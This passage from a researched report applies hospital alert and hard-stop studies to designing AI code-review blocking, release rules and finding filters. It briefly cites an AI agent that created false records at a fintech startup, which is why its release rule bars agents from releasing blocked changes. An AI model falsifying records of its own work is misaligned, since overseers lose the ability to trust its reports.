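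The desired response was to avoid reordering the drug that had set off the alert. Clinicians did this for 25% of the customised alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert as with the passive one (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). A modest benefit from the customised alert is still possible, but the trial found no evidence of one.

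A later trial at the University of California, San Francisco also found no benefit. Its hospitals wanted doctors to prescribe more anti-inflammatory painkillers so that patients would need fewer opioids. Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues (2023), in *A behavioral intervention to promote use of multimodal pain medication*, randomly assigned 1,200 clinicians to two versions of the admission form. In one version, they had to either order such a drug or click that the patient should not have it, but they did not have to give a reason. In the other, they could skip the question. Across 20,085 admissions, clinicians ordered the drugs 22% of the time with either version, and the hospitals removed the requirement.

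In a follow-up trial, *Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia* (2023), the same team ticked the order in advance for one group of clinicians, who could untick it, while the other group had to choose whether to order the drugs. Clinicians ordered them in 43% of admissions with the tick and 36% without it. When the patient's records gave a reason to avoid the drugs, clinicians ordered them about 25% of the time with the tick and 18% without it. Rates of harm were similar, and patients in the group with the tick did not have less pain or use fewer opioids. An AI reviewer that applies its own fix unless the author objects would probably also get more of its advice adopted, whether or not the advice is right.

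### What people write when they must give a reason

A required reason might still be useful if it showed what the person was thinking. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' medical centres in 2003 and 2004. Prescribers had to type a reason when they overrode a critical alert, but 53% of those entries were blank, possibly because the software accepted the space bar. Pharmacists rated only 20% as useful, meaning that the prescriber showed awareness of the danger and had acted to reduce it. "Patient has been taking combination" was a common entry, but a pharmacist can't tell from it whether the patient had tolerated the drugs.

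Lists of reasons prevent blank answers but not thoughtless ones. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected a year of alerts from ten American healthcare organisations, which together offered 177 reasons for overriding an alert. In about 85,000 overrides, the prescriber had chosen a reason unrelated to drug interactions. Many organisations used one list for every type of alert, so the lists included reasons such as "patient is NOT pregnant".

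Prescribers most often justified overriding an alert by saying they would monitor the patient or take precautions. At all but one organisation, they then had to order the monitoring separately and could easily forget. Others wrote "defer to pharmacist", though the software did not necessarily tell the pharmacist. Two of the ten organisations required a reason for every override, and their prescribers overrode 93% and 90% of alerts, compared with 91% overall. The organisations differed in other ways, but having to give a reason does not seem to have deterred many prescribers from overriding alerts.

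An override can be right even if the reason given for it is poor. The study of veterans' hospitals cites earlier research in which experts agreed with 95.6% of the overrides they examined. A good reason also doesn't prove that anyone thought about the finding, especially now that a language model can write a convincing one in seconds.

It is better for an override to require something a colleague can check. An engineer who disputes the AI's claim that an error check is missing could point to the line that handles the error or add a test that passes. If an engineer instead promises to fix the fault later, the system should create a task with an owner and a date before it accepts the override.

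Free text is more useful for finding faults in the alerts. *Cranky comments* reports that searching clinicians' typed override reasons, partly for words that suggested irritation, uncovered malfunctions in 26% of one organisation's active alert rules. An optional comment box may therefore be worth adding to an AI reviewer, if someone reads the complaints and can change the tool.

### A block that changed prescribing but delayed treatment

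*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a trial of a much stronger alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial involved warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause severe bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned prescribers who had ordered both drugs.

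The new alert told clinicians that the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past the alert by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or they could bypass the software by phoning the pharmacist. The block was only "nearly" hard because the first option did not need anyone else's agreement.

Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of the 194 blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the control group. But the trial ended about a month early because four patients in the group with the block received treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, says none of the four came to harm.

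The trial counted the alert as a success whenever a clinician did not repeat the order within ten minutes, so a success could still delay treatment. The count would have included a doctor who realised that the combination was dangerous, but also one whose patient needed both drugs and who was called away before phoning the pharmacist. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom thought that such distractions had probably caused the delays. The combination is sometimes the right treatment, and about 300 patients a year at these hospitals received it.

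If clinicians facing the block had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. They dropped 111, or 85 more, so there was one known delay for roughly every 21 extra orders stopped. Those delays might be justified if the block prevented serious bleeding, but the main measure counted orders, not bleeds. It may also have overstated the block's effect, because it probably did not count an order as a success if a doctor in the control group cancelled it an hour later, after a pharmacist's call.

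The hospitals' ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that denying it to the control group would be unethical. It then allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored patients for harm, and this monitoring revealed the delays. A software company could easily make the same mistake of assuming that blocks are beneficial. If it counts every blocked change that an author abandons as a fault prevented, it will include urgent security repairs that the AI wrongly blocked and their authors abandoned. Someone should follow up blocked work that nobody resubmits.

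### Where blocking has worked

The two Strom trials tested different drug combinations against different controls, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Other research suggests that hard stops change behaviour more than soft ones. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a review of 32 articles by Powers and colleagues (2018). Hard stops did better in three of the four studies that compared them directly with soft stops. Of the 15 studies that measured how clinicians delivered care, 11 found an improvement, but only half of the studies that measured patients' health did. None of the studies compared rates of harm under hard and soft stops, so there is little evidence on how often hard stops cause delays like those in Philadelphia.

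Some of the hard stops in the review failed because people worked around them. One required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a template for clinical notes, but doctors avoided the template, and the share who recorded the purpose did not rise. In another study, clinicians seem to have entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Hard stops met less resistance where hospitals involved users in the design, revised it repeatedly and responded quickly to complaints. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) likewise recommends including physicians and pharmacists in the decisions.

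Hospitals have since used hard stops to limit tests for *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. People who carry it harmlessly can also test positive, and may then get antibiotics they don't need. At UNC Medical Center, an alert introduced in 2020 had no effect. In 2022 the hospital adopted a hard stop that only a specialist physician could release, as Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023) describe in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*.

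Two other hospitals had an infection specialist approve every test before the laboratory ran it. *Diagnostic stewardship for Clostridioides difficile testing in an acute care hospital* reports that the share of tests outside the criteria fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Infections fell from 8.80 to 7.69 per 10,000 patient days, but this could be due to chance. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* found lower infection rates after a hard stop and no reported harm from delayed tests. Recorded infections can fall because doctors test fewer people, so the fall in unnecessary tests is the more reliable result.

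Hard stops suit these tests because the software can check some of the criteria against the patient's record, such as whether the patient has just had a laxative, and a specialist can judge the exceptions. A block can also come late enough to let other work continue. *Impact of a “Chart Closure” Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing* describes promising results from an alert that stopped clinicians from closing a patient's chart. The equivalent in software is to let engineers keep writing and testing a change but stop them from merging it.

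### Which findings should block

No trial has compared these levels of blocking for AI review of code or documents, so an organisation has to rely on the clinical evidence and its own records. It should choose a level separately for each type of finding, because the same AI reviewer may be very reliable at finding exposed passwords but unreliable at judging design.

Suppose the AI reports 100 exposed passwords and is right about 95. With a soft stop, authors fix 80 of those 95. A hard stop would catch the other 15 but wrongly hold up five changes. Now suppose the AI reports 100 designs as hard to maintain and is right about 50, of which authors fix 30 after a soft stop. A hard stop would catch the other 20 but wrongly hold up 50 changes. These figures are invented, but a silent trial of the AI reviewer and a record of what authors fix would supply real ones.

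The password rule is worth enforcing because a leaked password can do far more damage than a short delay. A clumsy design rarely does enough harm to justify holding up 50 sound changes, so the design rule is not worth enforcing. A finding should therefore block work only if it is both very likely to be right and serious if ignored. The language model's stated confidence is not enough, so something else, such as a failing test or a fixed rule, should confirm the finding wherever possible.

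The same approach works for documents. A law firm could block a filing if it cites a case that does not appear in any legal database, because a colleague can quickly check that. If the AI considers an argument weak, it should leave a note. Absolute blocks should be rarer still, since an organisation that uses one is assuming that nobody will ever have a good reason to proceed. It might use one to stop software from sending patients' records to a public website.

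### A release rule

A company that handles payments could adopt a rule like this:

1. The AI reviewer can block a change only if it exposes a password or lets a payment skip an authorisation check. A test or fixed rule must confirm the finding.
2. The system sends each blocked change to the senior engineer on duty for that part of the code. Neither the author nor an AI agent can release it.
3. If the engineer has not released or refused the change within 30 minutes, the request goes to a named deputy, and after another 30 minutes to the head of engineering.
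4. During an outage, the person leading the response can release a change at once. The engineer on duty reviews it by noon the next day, and it stays in place until they decide.
5. If more than one in ten blocks of a given type prove wrong in a month, findings of that type become soft stops.

The system sends the request itself because the Philadelphia block depended on a busy doctor remembering to make a phone call. UMass Memorial Medical Center made approval easier to request in its hard stop for *C. difficile* tests by putting a link in the alert to a chat with the doctors who could approve the test. The hard stop operated only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, according to Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) in *Influenza Positivity in Acute Myocardial Infarction Compared With Other Emergency Department Diagnoses*, an abstract whose title does not match its subject. If a hard stop operates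 when nobody is available to release it, it becomes an absolute block.

The 30-minute limit is an example, and each organisation should set its own according to how much damage a delay could do. To avoid false records like those at the financial technology startup, the rule bars AI agents from releasing changes.

Hospitals have had to make similar emergency rules for restricted antibiotics. *Evaluation of a successful fluoroquinolone restriction intervention among high-risk patients* describes a hard stop with a list of exemptions agreed in advance. Specialists answered requests for release from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., and treating doctors could give a conditional dose outside those hours. Texas Children's Hospital changed its rule after a sharp rise in overnight requests raised concerns about the strain on the doctors who approved them. Doctors there can now give one dose of meropenem without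 approval between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but must consult a specialist to continue the treatment (Hellner, Stimes and Palazzi, 2026, *Overnight Meropenem Approval at Stand-Alone Children's Hospital*). Such exceptions are common. According to *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, 61% of the American children's programmes that required approval let doctors start restricted drugs overnight.

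A temporary release can cause a new delay when it expires. Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* that treatment was interrupted in 24% of cases where a specialist's order followed a provisional one. The payments company's rule therefore keeps an emergency change in place until the engineer has reviewed it. If the release expired before then, the system might remove a working repair overnight and restart the outage.

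The last clause requires more than counting releases. Cloudflare's reviewers rarely force approval. Its blocks may nearly always be right, but some authors may find it quicker to rewrite sound code than to ask for a release. When the company checks a sample of changes that authors altered after a block, it should therefore count the block as wrong if the original code was sound.

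## Limiting the number of findings so that people read them

Under a release rule like the payments company's, only a few kinds of finding can block work. The rest are notes or soft stops, which help only if people read them. The organisation therefore has to decide how many findings its AI reviewer may raise, and accept that a shorter list will leave out some real faults.

### How often clinicians override alerts

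Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues that put the override rate for drug safety alerts at 49–96%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

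The override rate also depends on the type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 studies. Clinicians overrode 82–97% of alerts about doses, 56–96% of those about drug interactions, 46–95% of those about allergies and 2–87% of those about drugs that are risky for older patients. In one study of outpatient care, prescribers overrode 29% of alerts about duplicate drugs but 85% of suggestions to switch to a drug on the preferred list.

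Some of these differences are easy to explain. Software can reliably recognise a duplicate, and the prescriber can delete it in a moment. An interaction alert often describes a risk that the prescriber already knows about and plans to monitor. Allergy alerts depend on the patient's recorded allergies, which may be wrong, and prescribers often override these alerts because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction.

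Reported rates also vary because researchers measure acceptance differently. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reports that, in the three studies that used both methods, acceptance was about twice as high when measured by whether the prescription later changed as when measured by clicks on the alert. A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, since many overrides are right, but it does mean that clinicians spend most of their time with alerts dismissing them.

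### Overload and learned distrust

Alert fatigue has two main explanations, which call for different remedies. One is overload, in which people get more warnings than they have time to judge and miss good ones along with bad. The other is learned distrust, in which people find that the warnings seldom matter and stop reading them even when they have time. Removing findings of any kind relieves overload, but distrust eases only if a larger share of the remaining findings is worth reading.

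The number of alerts and distrust of them are both plausible reasons why people ignore them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, more than anyone could weigh properly. Hussain and colleagues illustrate distrust with a 1997 plane crash before which control tower staff had switched off a low-altitude alarm because it gave so many false alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of those about milder reactions and 98.5% of those about life-threatening ones. Many of these overrides may have been right, but such similar rates suggest that severity hardly affected how clinicians responded.

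Ancker and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians' fixed-rule software produced about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and blood tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that relationship is causal, a clinician who goes from three reminders a visit to four will accept slightly fewer in total, because four reminders at 70% of the old acceptance rate yield as many acceptances as 2.8 reminders at the old rate.

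Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. This held after the researchers allowed for the number of reminders per visit, so volume alone does not explain it. They counted repeats as a form of overload but used them as a stand-in for false alarms, which teach people to distrust alerts. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, though annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed each visit was.

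Low acceptance could be causing the repeated reminders, rather than the reverse, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may well come back at the next visit. The drug alerts don't show which is true, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, meaning that people stop noticing a warning after seeing it for long enough, whatever its quality. They followed six new reminders, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the decline was probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier study, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, these results give an organisation more reason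 to remove poor findings than to change how findings look every few months.

Asking people whether they feel overwhelmed may miss the worst cases of distrust. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, some hospital doctors said poor alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on the alerts.

### What a stricter filter gains and loses

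In the 1,000-item example, the AI reported 58 of the 100 serious faults. Suppose those 58 are scattered among 4,000 findings, most of them trivial or wrong, and each finding takes two minutes to read. A stricter filter cuts the list to 400 findings but removes eight of the 58 serious faults. These figures are invented, like the others in the example.

| | All findings | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
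| Findings | 4,000 | 400 |
| Serious faults among them | 58 | 50 |
| Share that are serious | 1.45% | 12.5% |
| Time to read them all | 133 hours | 13 hours |
| Reading time per serious fault | 2.3 hours | 16 minutes |

The 3,600 findings that the filter removes contain eight serious faults, or one in 450. Recovering them would take 120 hours of reading, or 15 hours per fault. That is worth the time for a fault that could expose customers' payment details, but few faults are that bad. The filter should therefore let through findings about the most dangerous types of fault, even when the AI is unsure of them.

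The long list is better than the short one only if people read it almost as carefully. If they act on all 50 serious findings in the short list, they have to act on at least 50 of the 58 in the long one, or 86%, to do as well. If they have only 40 hours, they can read 1,200 of the 4,000 findings in the long list, including about 17 serious ones if they read in no particular order. In the same time, they can read the whole short list and have nearly 27 hours left to examine the work itself.

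With the short list, people also have to find the eight dropped faults on their own. If they still catch 70% of the faults the AI doesn't report, 15 faults get through, compared with 12.6 when they act on every serious finding in the long list. But if the long list tires them and h, the share of unreported faults they catch, falls to 30%, 29.4 get through, even if they fix every serious fault the AI reported.

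All this depends on the filter ranking findings well. A filter that kept 400 findings at random would keep only about six of the serious ones. Someone should read a sample of what the filter removes before the organisation relies on it, and again whenever the model changes.

### Choosing which findings to remove

Many organisations start by sorting findings into severity tiers so that people can read the worst ones first. But when Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 articles on drug alerts, they saw no sign that prescribers accepted tiered alerts more often. Tiers have more effect when each one requires a different response. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist hospital in Shanghai where rule-based software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

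| Level | What the doctor had to do | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Because the alert levels differed in force as well as severity, we can't tell how much the severity label itself mattered. But reminders made up 42% of the alerts and accounted for only 1.3% of the prescriptions stopped, so the hospital could remove them with little loss, unless doctors learn something from them that they apply later.

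The same hospital also gained from adding alerts. The new ones were worth acting on, and the higher number did not put doctors off. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the dosing rule for a nasal spray given to children. Alerts about the spray's dose rose from between two and four a month to about 3,000 in May, and over the year the hospital stopped 85% of the prescriptions that triggered them. The share of all flagged prescriptions that it stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December.

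Reviewers can use context to remove findings that are true in general but irrelevant to the case. Staff in intensive care already watch their patients closely, so many drug interactions matter less there than on an ordinary ward. A Dutch trial limited the alerts in intensive care to drug combinations that are high-risk in that setting. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial's stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to the new alerts at different times, in random order. With the shorter list, staff in the nine units gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that the trial included 9,887 patients, whose stays in intensive care were shorter,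 and that staff monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations properly.

This trial is the best evidence that a shorter list can make care safer, because it was randomised and measured which drugs patients received. Most research on alert fatigue measures only whether clinicians accepted the alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, of which only five assessed clinical outcomes.

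*Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies in which general practitioners valued reminders but complained that there were too many and that the reminders took too little account of the individual patient. For code, a team can provide comparable context by giving the AI reviewer the surrounding files and the team's conventions, so that it does not ask for an error check that another function already makes.

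Repeated findings are probably the safest to remove. In the New York records, repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode repeats of it for the same patient 99.9% of the time. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* likewise found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug.

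Even well-targeted alerts become less effective this way. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts based on patients' genes. Clinicians accepted 63% of them. Its counts imply that they accepted 96% of the alerts for patients who had not been prescribed this kind of painkiller before, but only 40% of the alerts for other patients.

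A repeat can still be useful if something has changed. When clinicians had acted on a reminder once, they acted on about half of its later repeats, perhaps because some tests need to be done again. An AI reviewer should therefore raise a dismissed finding again only if someone has changed the relevant code. A finding that blocks work can stay open without a new comment on every run.

Another option is to send findings to someone better placed to judge them. In the review by Hussain and colleagues, the only alternative that appeared to raise acceptance was sending drug alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber. Prescribers may take advice more readily from a colleague than from a pop-up, and pharmacists screen out irrelevant alerts. But screening alone raises the acceptance rate, so a higher rate does not prove that more errors were fixed. Only four of the studies in the comparison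 involved pharmacists, and these mostly concerned antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function.

Routing findings to someone else also fails if that person has no time to review them. In Shanghai, pharmacists who were online had 30 seconds to respond before the software issued the prescription anyway. They reviewed only about 1% of the flagged prescriptions, and about a fifth of those reviews timed out. Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026) reports that pharmacists, too, receive excessive alerts. A company that sends every security finding to its two security engineers may only be transferring the backlog to them.

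Finally, an organisation can stop reporting the types of findings that nobody acts on. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell modestly, from 93% to 86%, after the hospital removed irrelevant drug interaction alerts. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, but prescribers still rejected 60% of the rest.

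Before retiring a finding, someone should check whether people ignore it because it reaches them at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. In such a case, it is better to correct the trigger than to remove the alert. Hospitals are often reluctant to switch alerts off because each might prevent a rare disaster. But the risk varies a good deal. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, a study of five Australian hospitals, found that only 0.5% of 37,229 potential interactions harmed a patient. If a fault could be disastrous, an organisation should keep the finding even when people ignore it, and try to make it more accurate.

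### Noise in language-model review

Measurements of noise in AI code review are harder to interpret than hospital override rates. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied three software projects at Beko, a home appliance company that introduced a reviewer built on GPT-4 between November 2023 and April 2024. The AI reviewer left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, while human reviewers left about 0.3. Cloudflare reports a similar number for its newer system, about 3.3 findings per pull request.

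Beko's developers had to label each comment before they could merge the change. They marked 73.8% as resolved, with a range of 55% to 90% across projects, and declined to act on the rest. That looks far better than a hospital's 80% override rate, but the researchers counted only 157 code updates after review comments, 88 before a human reviewer had commented and 69 afterwards. That seems few for roughly 1,000 resolved comments, even though one update can address several. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have clicked "resolved" without changing anything.

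In this study too, a developer complained that every fix triggered a new review and that comments after the first round were often redundant. Pull requests took an average of 8 hours 20 minutes to close, up from 5 hours 52 minutes, though they closed faster in one project. The study can't show how much of the extra time went into real improvements and how much into dealing with unhelpful comments. The tool ran on GPT-4, so the rates are also out of date.

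Tuning an AI reviewer to make fewer comments can also make it miss more defects. In the benchmark described earlier, Gemini Code Assist's comments were mostly useful, but it missed most of the known defects. A tool like that would cause little alert fatigue but leave people to find most of the defects themselves.

### Why silence can raise missed cases

The filter calculation was based on the assumption that people search just as well when the AI does not report a fault as when they have no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. In selective prediction, an AI withholds output that is uncertain or likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the person.

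Researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, who decided how to treat hospital patients with breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians judged three cases alone, then six more with an older machine-learning model that gave a separate score for each disease. A random half saw every score. For the others, the researchers hid the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, behind the message "the model defers to you". They chose which scores to hide by looking up the true diagnoses, so this filter was far better than any real one.

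| Decisions where the filter would hide the score | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented commission errors, in which clinicians gave unneeded treatments because of those scores. It did not reduce missed treatments, which were as common as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. The overall difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

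Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the diseases with visible scores and less to the one without. If an AI reviewer leaves three comments on a file's error handling and none on its tax calculation, a code reviewer could likewise assume the calculation is correct or check it less carefully.

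If a filter had the same effect in the 1,000-item example, h would fall from 70% to about 59%, and 20 or 21 faults would get through instead of 15. That is still fewer than the 30 that people miss without AI, but the additional missed faults would offset much of the benefit of the time saved. This effect comes from a study of treatment decisions, so its size may be quite different in code review.

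Most AI reviewers give people even less information than the clinicians had. When a file has no comments, a human reviewer can't tell whether the AI found nothing, found something that the filter removed, or had no way to judge. Listing what the AI did not assess would at least separate these cases, but the experiment gives little reason to think such a notice is enough.

Experience may help more. Clinicians who had used decision support before missed treatments 2 percentage points more often when the AI deferred than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points for the rest. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, which may explain the difference. A team could still try having new reviewers practice on a few changes with serious faults that the filter had hidden, and then showing them what they missed.

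## Protecting reviewers' time, attention and skill

A shorter list of findings saves reviewers time, but that saving disappears if AI tools double the amount of work they have to review. Months of checking AI output may also make reviewers less attentive, and perhaps less skilled at finding faults. An organisation has to know which problem it has before it picks a remedy, because tired reviewers recover with rest, while those who have lost a skill need practice.

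### What reviewers do when output doubles

The company whose technology chief ordered engineers to merge twice as many pull requests is an example of how too much work affects review. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, while the company was adopting language-model tools such as Claude Code. The order did not require AI review, but AI review bots spread to most pull requests at about the same time, so the study can't separate the bots' effect from the workload's.

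By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
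| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to review only a fixed number closely, and most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review. The total number of pull requests tripled while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, so roughly nine times as many had no human review.

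The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer who wanted to read everything would have had about three and a half times as much code to read. Few people can read that much more with the same care. A reviewer who approved without comment may still have looked at the code, since a simple change may need no comment and a bot may already have made the obvious one.

Anyone watching only merge times could have missed this. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure then fell, but only because fewer pull requests got a close review. Among closely reviewed pull requests, one in ten still took longer than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

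The best evidence that thinner review did little harm is that the rates of reversals and repairs stayed flat. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week or two than to open a new feature. However, this comparison does not link bug fixes to the code that needed them. Bug fixes per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times and new features by 2.1 times, and the researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They also had no data on incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

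Even if quality held up, the reason could be that the AI bots caught what people no longer looked for, or that the old human reviews had caught few serious faults. In the first case the company now depends heavily on its AI reviewer, while in the second it loses little by dropping some human reviews.

### What reviewers say about the load

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, three of whom work at Microsoft, 41% of those who answered felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. Code review was more mentally draining than before AI-assisted coding for 56%, while 24% did not find it so. One of the 24 interviewees said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

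AI review did not seem to make reviewers' workload easier to manage. None of the four measures tested, which covered how much people used AI for review and how often they saw its comments, was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Yet 68% of those who used it said it made their reviewing faster. Reviewers may have spent the time saved on the longer queue, or the gain may be smaller than they think.

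The 46% who often worried that they had relied on AI too much may overlap with the 78% who said it had improved their reviewing. A reviewer can write better comments on the faults an AI points out and still search less for other faults. Developers described practices that helped with most of their problems with AI review, such as wordy or inaccurate comments, but described none for over-reliance.

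The survey collected the opinions of 2,590 people, about 9% of those invited. Their answers are good evidence of where reviewers feel strain, but they don't show how many faults got through or whether the practices developers liked would have stopped any.

### Whether reviewers relax over months

Reviewers may also look less closely because they have seen many AI-written changes go well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The 11,429 reviews came from popular open-source projects over about seven months of 2025.

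As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, they approved more of it. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

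Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation, in which people respond less to something after meeting it many times. They rule out two simpler explanations. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes were not getting smaller either. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that someone who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but keep inspecting just as closely.

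That last step is weak, because the number of comments depends on how many faults the code has as well as on how hard the reviewer looks. If the code improves, an equally careful reviewer will approve more of it and make fewer comments. The agents did receive updates during 2025.

People may also have become better at using coding agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that, for 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests in their sample, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. If these developers learn to give clearer instructions as they gain experience, the agents' code will improve and the developers' rising approval rates will be justified. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time, but this would not show whether reviewers had become less careful or better at instructing agents. They acknowledge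 that they did not measure the code's quality.

Agarwal and colleagues also found a trend that seems to run the other way. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, much the same as for human-written code. Both results can be right, because this one measures whether anyone reviewed the code, not how closely they reviewed it. But such findings depend heavily on definitions. Agents' code appeared to get either more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether Agarwal and colleagues counted the developer who ran the agent as an independent reviewer.

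Habituation is therefore plausible but unproven. When a team's approvals rise and its comments fall, either a better agent or less attentive reviewers could explain the change, so the team has good reason to examine a sample of what it approved.

### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

The evidence on skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Their result appears to be the one that the International AI Safety Report cites as evidence of skill loss.

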